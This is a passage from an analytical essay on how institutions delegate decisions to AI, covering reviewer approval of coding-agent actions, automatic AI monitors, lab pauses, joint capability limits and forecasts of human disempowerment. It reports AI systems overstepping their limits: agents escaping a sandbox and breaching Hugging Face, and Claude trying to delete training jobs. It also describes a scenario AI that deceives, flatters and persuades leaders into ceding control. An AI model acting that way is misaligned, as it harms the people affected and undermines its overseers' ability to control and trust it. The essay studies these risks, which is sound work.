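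*Habituation at the Gate* favours habit as the explanation, because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut back most on comments. The paper's argument is that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agent would approve more code but inspect it just as closely. This is doubtful, because a reviewer with good grounds for trust should spend less time inspecting. To tell habit from justified trust, researchers would have to plant errors in the code and see which reviewers notice them.

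### Testing the reviewers

Anthropic paid for a test in which 1,053 professional testers worked on a coding task in a safe environment. Partway through each session, one permission request was replaced by a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic gave the same commands to an automatic check, a second AI model that decides whether to block an action.

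| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automatic check allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automatic check caught 89%. Adding the testers to the check would have stopped only six more commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% once they had seen 50 or more requests. Boredom is the obvious explanation, but people who click without reading would also reach 50 requests soonest, so they may account for more of the later decisions.

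Real users may do better than the testers, who had no code of their own to lose. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, which probably made them easier for the automated check to catch. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped, the check missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Some of the 52 were included because an employee had refused the action, so attentive people do sometimes stop real mistakes. Anthropic concedes that the check is arguably a step backwards for anyone who examines every request.

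Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own settings and may have given the agent different kinds of work. The comparison also doesn't show how often sessions under each setting were flagged.

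Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, reached a similar view of human review in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms and found that people are mostly unable to do the checking the policies expect. The promise of a human check also makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and shifts blame from those who chose it to whoever approved its output. Green wanted institutions to produce evidence that human oversight works before they rely on it, and the approve button in Claude Code falls far short of that standard.

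Older research explains part of the problem. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* describes a 1999 flight simulation in which people with an automated aid missed 41% of the problems the aid failed to flag, while people without one missed 3%. Patriot crews who had learned to trust their software were in a similar position. The post also cites research on companies that make an outside committee approve each software change, which found that the committees slowed the work without reducing failures.

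But human review fails under particular conditions, so Green's criticism shouldn't be applied to every kind of review. Claude Code's users push back on plans more than ten times as often as on single actions. They review plans less often, and they have information about the goal that the agent lacks. Supermarket managers who overrode their ordering software had a similar advantage in information.

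### Who decides what an agent may do?

Anthropic made an automatic check of the agent's actions the default for most individual and small-team users of Claude Code on 14 August 2026, and in late October began extending it to most of its Claude apps. The check lets safe actions through, blocks those it considers destructive or unauthorised, and hands the decision back to a person after repeated blocks. Staff told the programmer Willison that almost everyone at Anthropic uses it. OpenAI's rival product, Codex, also has a mode in which a separate reviewing agent gives final approval, according to Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels*.

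Users keep formal authority, since they can change the rules or go back to approving actions by hand, and a company's administrators can switch the check off. Real authority has moved partly to the second AI model and partly to Anthropic, which wrote the 20-plus default rules about what to block, because most people never change a default. Lenders lost some control in the same way when they adopted a general credit score that someone else had designed.

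Anthropic also has a commercial reason to prefer this arrangement, because agents that don't stop to ask can do more work. Business customers who adopted the check submit about 25% more code changes, though this may partly reflect which customers chose to adopt it. A company that insisted on manual approval would have to believe it was worth the lost output, but given what the testers missed, the approval would mostly be a formality.

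Little in this record suggests that users' wish for control slowed delegation much. The default setting slowed delegation, but many users had bypassed it before Anthropic changed it. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to systems that customers depend on.

### How long have AI companies held back?

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, wrote on 30 November 2026 that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. They define this aim broadly in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which says that AI should leave people with more power to act. They also argue that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep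 Humans in Control*).

That statement is a purer expression of the wish for control than any on record from a loan officer or stock-exchange specialist, because it would still apply if the machine worked perfectly. But it is about humanity's control. Altman may also want to remain in charge of OpenAI, though the essay isn't evidence of that.

Other leaders say similar things. Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, insisted in late November that people should never "surrender human free will" to AI and that AI should stay subject to democratic processes. Amodei was responding to a news story about Anthropic employees who thought very advanced AI might eventually take over some decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta has warned against a "handover" of society, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic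 chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

These companies have also taken steps that slowed them down. In August 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the environment they were supposed to stay in and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In response, OpenAI paused parts of its work on its most advanced models. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep advancing at full speed for much longer.

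The company later said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped, and that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

Anthropic's delay is more unusual because no incident prompted it. In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to improve their models more slowly, so that work on the risks could keep up. In November, he announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) The extra time was mainly for protecting the model from theft and improving its alignment, according to a passage reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six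 Weeks*.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company calls this rule experimental. This small restriction is one of the few that limit what an AI company delegates to its own AI.

### More delegation inside the companies

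AI companies are slowing some of their work down but also letting AI do more of it. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code in September and is speeding up development of the next model, according to The Straits Times. That figure doesn't show how often a person chose what to build or changed Claude's code. If Anthropic's engineers work like other users of Claude Code, they still make most of the planning decisions.

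However, mistakes in carrying out a plan can be expensive inside an AI company. During one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to delete training jobs running on hundreds of chips. Anthropic reports that the automatic check blocked the commands before they ran. That check was done by another AI model, and a person was involved only if Claude then asked what to do.

AI may soon contribute more to the research itself. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Pachocki thinks the algorithms used to train AI could improve in a burst as early as 2027, with AI helping to make the discoveries. If AI doubled the speed of a company's research, the company could make no progress for six weeks of the year and still achieve nearly 1.8 times as much as it used to in a full year. Progress could therefore be faster than before even with a delay as long as Anthropic's.

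A company that withholds a model from customers can still use it internally. This looks cautious and would make the public safer from misuse, but it could be the worst arrangement for human control. The most capable and least trusted model would be working inside the company, perhaps on its own successor, where few outsiders could watch it. Lotz reports that Anthropic has started to let evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. This should make internal use easier to monitor.

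### What would make the companies stop holding back?

Fear of lawsuits, scandal or regulation can make a company hold back even if nobody there minds losing control. As with the purchasing manager, we can get some idea of the motive in each case by asking what would make the company stop holding back.

| What the company did or proposed | Length | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models | Unspecified, in September | Presumably, a fix for whatever let an agent escape |
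| Anthropic delayed pretraining | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment |
| Anthropic waits before using new models in research | 14 days per model | The end of the 14 days |
| OpenAI wants a limit on AI's abilities relative to people's | No limit set yet | Better safety methods and greater human abilities |

An owner who cared only about profit, and not about keeping control, might well have paused work too, because few businesses want to buy an agent that breaks out of the environment it is supposed to stay in. OpenAI also had reason to fear lawsuits and bad publicity after its agents broke into another company's systems.

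Anthropic's six-week delay is harder to explain by liability, because nothing had gone wrong. Concern for its reputation may have contributed, since the company announced the delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading, and a reputation for responsibility is part of what it sells. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits join because of some responsible practice. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in adopting the practice. Amodei calls this a race to the top and believes it partly offsets the commercial pressure to cut corners.

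Companies may also be acting in anticipation of new laws. Lotz notes that calls for restrictions on AI were growing as power in Washington was about to shift. A company that already follows a rule has less to fear if it becomes law, and may get to help write it. Amodei's essay proposed five principles for legislation, including outside testing and speed limits on AI that improves itself, and presented Anthropic's own measures as first steps towards them.

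Of the four limits, only the one OpenAI proposes would remain if researchers proved that advanced AI was perfectly safe, because it depends partly on how capable people are. It is the best evidence that leaders of AI companies want humans to keep control for its own sake, but it is also the only one that hasn't yet required anyone to give anything up.

### A joint limit on capability

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), first suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If a model gives the next three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity,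 which they call loss.

Pachocki wanted companies to adopt common limits based on this and other measurements, with each promising not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Altman and Brockman took up the idea eight days later. Their version limits how far AI may exceed people, and the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A company must show that it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to Constantin, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

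Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, because it describes a model only after pretraining. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks such as writing code. This can make the model much more capable without changing the loss measured earlier.

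Lorica points out that two of OpenAI's older models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss after pretraining but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone would have treated the two models the same. It would also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

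Kaplan's objection is about how capability is measured, and a limit could combine several measures. A bigger difficulty is that a limit on capability doesn't directly limit delegation. A company could keep its models below the agreed level and still let them run nearly all of its research with no human checking, while a company with a stronger model might delegate very little to it. If the aim is to keep people in charge, companies would also have to agree on which decisions a human must make, and it is much harder to check whether they keep those promises than to check a test score.

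Someone outside the company would need to check even the score, because each company measures its own models. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures helps competitors see where OpenAI stands, and a company under pressure may no longer want to share its figures. In the repeated game described earlier, joint restraint between rivals depends on discovering cheating quickly.

### Can one company slow down alone?

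OpenAI argues that companies need shared rules so that the cautious ones aren't left behind. Many AI company employees seem to agree. In July 2026, more than 1,200 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to help with a plan to slow down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In their letter, quoted in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), they asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools for "deliberately" pacing automated AI research.

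Support for joint limits is weaker evidence of a company's motives than it seems. A company might support them because it can't slow down alone, because it hopes to hold its rivals back, or because it wants credit for caution without giving anything up. Stronger evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both paused some work without any agreement, showing that one company can slow down alone for a few weeks.

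How much a company loses by pausing depends on the size of its lead. Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company 13 weeks ahead that pauses for six weeks loses nearly half its lead if its rival carries on. The loss is smaller if the rival depends on the leader. Lifland and colleagues argue that a slowdown in America would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less worth stealing. If half of a rival's progress came from copying, a six-week pause would shorten the lead by only about three weeks. An American competitor with its own research would not be slowed in this way.

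Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take a pause of several years. America's lead is far shorter than that, so Lifland thinks such a pause probably requires an agreement with China, and wants companies to pause their research as soon as possible to gain time to negotiate one. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first, and favours slowing down without stopping. But Amodei also estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which would limit how much American companies can slow down without China's cooperation.

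## What do these cases predict for more advanced AI?

Institutions delegated fastest where rivals could punish delay and the people losing power couldn't block the change. Scoring other decisions on the same conditions gives a rough forecast of which ones people will hand over first, once AI can make them at least as well as people do. A decision gets 0, 1 or 2 points on each of five conditions, and a higher total means more pressure to delegate.

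- Rivalry: 2 if an institution that keeps humans deciding could soon lose customers, money or a war to one that doesn't, and 0 if no rival could take anything from it.
- Speed: 2 if the decision goes stale before a person can check it, and 0 if it can wait for weeks.
- Reversibility: 2 if someone can cheaply undo a mistake, and 0 if nobody can.
- Secrecy: 2 if rivals can't see whether an institution has delegated, which makes agreements to hold back fragile, and 0 if they easily can.
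- No veto: 2 if the person losing power can't block the change, and 0 if that person can.

This method gives Amazon's stock orders a 9 and American interest rates a 1, which fits what happened. That is a weak test, because the conditions come from the same cases. The scores below are inferences from those cases, not taken from any published forecast.

| Decision | Rivalry | Speed | Reversibility | Secrecy | No veto | Total |
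|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting software changes | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Responding to cyberattacks | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Purchasing | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Company strategy | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Government budgets | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Nuclear launch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The expected order of delegation runs from the top of the table to the bottom. Software and cyber defence are tied, but software comes first because many programmers have already stopped checking each action the AI takes. Cyber defence needs speed more, but cutting off a hospital's servers by mistake could hurt patients before anyone restores the connection. Changing one score by a point could reorder the top three or tie the bottom two, but it couldn't move company strategy from fourth place.

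In company strategy, real authority will probably move to AI long before formal authority does. A chief executive can keep the title and the final say while accepting nearly everything an AI adviser proposes, and rivals would not know. Deloitte's *Decision making with AI* reports that 60% of executives regularly use AI to support their decisions. It also cites a projection by the research firm Gartner that AI agents will augment or automate half of business decisions by 2027. Neither figure measures delegation, since an executive who reads an AI summary and then ignores it could count towards both.

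Governments also compete, but slowly. *AI National Security Scenarios* includes among the dangers states face both national decline from adopting AI too slowly and the displacement of human decision-makers from adopting it too much. Legislators can refuse to give up their vote on the budget, so AI may draft most of the budget for years before anyone proposes letting AI decide it.

Adding points gives too little weight to a veto held by someone whom rivals can't remove, which should count for more than 2 points. If AI learned to find submarines, the nuclear scores for rivalry and speed would both rise to 2, and the total would rise to 6, the same as for company strategy. But a president would still be much less likely than a company to delegate, because nobody could undo a mistaken launch and almost nobody could overrule a president who refused to delegate.

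A veto also preserves a person's authority over a decision, but the decision may come to matter less. In the interview with Wiblin, David Duvenaud points out that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but mostly missed out on the new wealth. A finance minister might keep control of the budget while companies run by AI come to matter more than anything the budget pays for.

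### Published forecasts

Kulveit and colleagues expect institutions that give in to competitive pressure to displace those that resist, but they don't say when or in what order this will happen. They do describe a process that could make delegation happen sooner. Once people expect a machine to take over a job, companies and workers stop investing in the skills the job needs, so the human alternative starts to get worse before the machine is ready. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies to look for ways around rules that require human oversight, and to look harder the more money those rules cost them.

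*AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, follows a fictional American company whose AI outperforms the best human programmers by March 2027. From June the AI advises on the company's strategy and its dealings with the government. Staff are sceptical at first, but the AI's good record on short-term decisions wins them over. It tends to flatter them, which makes it less useful where results are hard to judge.

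By the autumn a newer model runs the company's cybersecurity, and researchers find signs that it is working against them. A Chinese rival is two months behind. In the ending the writers found most plausible, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the model. Senior officials rely on its successor's advice by December, and the armed forces speed up their use of the successor in 2028. The AI still needs permission for high-level decisions, but "authorities almost always accept its recommendations".

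This sequence is close to the order in the table, although strategic advice comes before cyber defence. The leaders in the story want to keep control. The president asks whether the AIs are really on America's side, and the company reassures him. Officers dislike taking humans out of the loop, but the AI persuades them that China is building terrifying weapons. The leaders fail to keep control because they depend on the AI for evidence. This outcome requires a misaligned AI, so the story doesn't contradict Davidson, whose confidence in leaders assumes an aligned one. The writers also wrote a second ending that starts from the same vote and leaves humans in control.

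In August 2026 the forecasters compared the scenario with events. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts actual progress at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75% of that pace, a leading AI company would by mid-2027 rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The comparison mostly covers what AI can do, so it is much weaker evidence about what leaders will let it do. One political prediction was already wrong, since China had apparently not merged its companies' AI projects. The group's forecasts now assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out any delay that a wish for control might cause.

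Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast, like *AI 2027*, involves a great deal of delegation, though the two sound like opposites. In a slide presentation, Narayanan compares the Industrial Revolution with the shift of human work towards instructing and supervising AI. In *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum interprets Narayanan as expecting AI to make most of the decisions of a chief executive like Tim Cook, but admits that this may be a misunderstanding.

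The forecast depends on whether a person supervising an AI does better than the AI alone. After losing at chess to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov argued for about twenty years that a human and a computer together would beat the strongest computer. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the human partner had become useless by around 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor agree and attribute this to the machine's speed, but they think many other fields are so unpredictable that trained people already perform about as well as anything could. *AI is Not Normal Technology* offers protein structure prediction as a counterexample, where human methods had stalled at about 40% accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%.

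Human chief executives may keep control of business strategy for a long time if luck decides most outcomes, because keeping them in charge would then cost shareholders little. If skill matters as much as it does in chess, a company will lose money each time its chief executive overrides the AI, and the owners will eventually notice.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson considers a future in which alignment is solved but all humans still lose power. He guesses that this is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He treats slightly misaligned AI as a separate case, and doubts it would last long because people could set millions of AI systems to work on fixing it. He had spent only a couple of days on the question.

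Duvenaud puts the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70–80%. His estimate is closer to Davidson's than it looks, because it covers every cause of such a loss. In the future Duvenaud considers most likely, people gradually lose some influence and then either fail to align AI or suffer a much faster takeover. Davidson would count that as a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

### How does advanced AI differ from earlier automation?

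Executives have mostly automated other people's decisions so far. A credit scorecard, for example, could replace a loan officer but not the executive who bought it. The people displaced could often find other work, as many of Amazon's managers did. Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones, which AI may also be able to do. More advanced AI should therefore strengthen executives' wish to keep control, because a chief executive whose AI can run the whole company has no more complex role to move into.

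The same generality makes the loss of control harder to notice. A lender that bought its first scorecard knew that it was changing how it made decisions. A firm whose AI agent already handles invoices can let it choose suppliers too with a few clicks, and may not realize that it is making a similar change.

Leaders could also switch earlier systems off, which made automation less risky to try. The Air Force stopped Patriot batteries from firing, and a Chinese lender brought back its loan officers after more than two years without them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives several reasons why an off switch might not be enough for advanced AI, including people's dependence on the system and the difficulty of detecting that something is wrong. A leader who understands this has a stronger reason to refuse to delegate at the start. After delegating, the same leader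 may want control just as much but be unable to get it back.

The third difference is that an AI system can advise leaders on what control they would lose by delegating to it. The tools in past cases, such as bankers' scorecards, could not do this. If the AI's advice is truthful, the wish to keep control becomes more effective, because leaders can refuse the steps that would remove them from power. If the AI flatters them or tries to gain more authority for itself, it weakens that motive by making each step look harmless.

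Davidson describes a scenario in which flattering AI wins the market. Even the AI companies might then have no truthful model to consult, because they won't admit to themselves that they have stopped offering one. He doubts that this would go so far. He argues that AI has to be truthful where people can check its answers, and that this honesty may well carry over to other questions. Employees would also want honest models for their own use.

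*AI 2027* makes the opposite guess, that training produces honesty only where trainers can verify the answer. The disagreement matters here because nobody can check today whether a particular delegation will cause a leader to lose control in ten years. An AI could therefore be wrong or misleading about this without anyone finding out in time.

### Is it bad to delegate to well-aligned AI?

Davidson thinks refusing to delegate to AI could be a grave mistake, because people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent. An AI that shared their aims might give them more effective control over events by getting them more of what they want. If so, the wish to keep control does harm whenever it delays delegation, much as planners lost their employers money by changing forecasts they should have left alone.

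In a comment on the post, Kulveit asked whom the AI would be aligned with. A government's AI might serve the state as an institution, in which case officials would come to rubber-stamp its decisions. Or it might serve the president personally, which would turn a republic into a dictatorship. Davidson asked in response why officials wouldn't see the first outcome coming and change the AI's goals. He said less about the second, a concentration of power that he considers more likely.

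Duvenaud's argument for keeping humans in charge applies even if they are unwise. People who stay in control can still let some other kind of being inherit the future if they later conclude that it should. If competition determines the outcome instead, the result may be a future that nobody wanted. This is a good reason for people to keep the ability to take decisions back, but not to make every decision personally. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that delegation alone does not disempower people who keep effective decision rights, alternatives to the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

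Even someone who agrees with Davidson has a reason to wait while nobody can be sure that an AI is aligned. Suppose delegating a decision gains 1 unit a year if the AI is aligned and permanently loses 100 if it isn't, and that a year of testing would catch half of misaligned systems. Waiting a year forgoes 1 unit if the AI is aligned and avoids an average loss of 50 if it isn't, so it is worthwhile if the chance of misalignment is above about 2%. A leader who delays out of love of power may therefore do some good by accident. As tests improve and the chance of misalignment falls, that benefit disappears, but the leader may still be reluctant to delegate.

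### What should observers look for?

Davidson also argues that people could respond to a gradual loss of influence as it happened, with AI's help. That works only if somebody is measuring the loss. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes and how much money AI spends without supervision. Neither measure would show why people delegated. The events below would be better evidence of that.

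| Event | Suggests that the wish for control matters | Suggests that competition decides |
|---|---|---|
| AI clearly beats a company's executives at strategic decisions in a fair trial | They go on deciding for years and keep their jobs | They delegate within a year or two, or the owners replace them |
| Investigators plant errors in AI advice to senior officials | Officials catch most of them | Officials approve most of them |
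| Politicians win office by promising human approval of important decisions | They enforce it, and inspectors find real checking | They drop the promise or reduce it to a formality |
| An AI company finds signs that its best model is deceiving it, with a rival two months behind | It stops using the model until it understands the problem | It makes a quick fix and carries on |
| AI advisers warn leaders against a profitable delegation | Leaders take the advice | Leaders find a more agreeable adviser |

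The trial in the first row has to show decisively that the AI does better than the executives, because keeping executives who still outperform it is good business and wouldn't show a wish to keep control. For the third row, Duvenaud has predicted that governments will repeatedly promise human oversight, find it too ineffective to implement, and frustrate their voters.

A lasting agreement between the United States and China would be the strongest evidence for Davidson's side. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends, but does not predict, an agreement that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, thinks people are more likely than not to lose control if the race continues as it is. To count as evidence, an agreement would have to limit something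 both governments badly wanted to do, and survive the first time one suspected the other of cheating.
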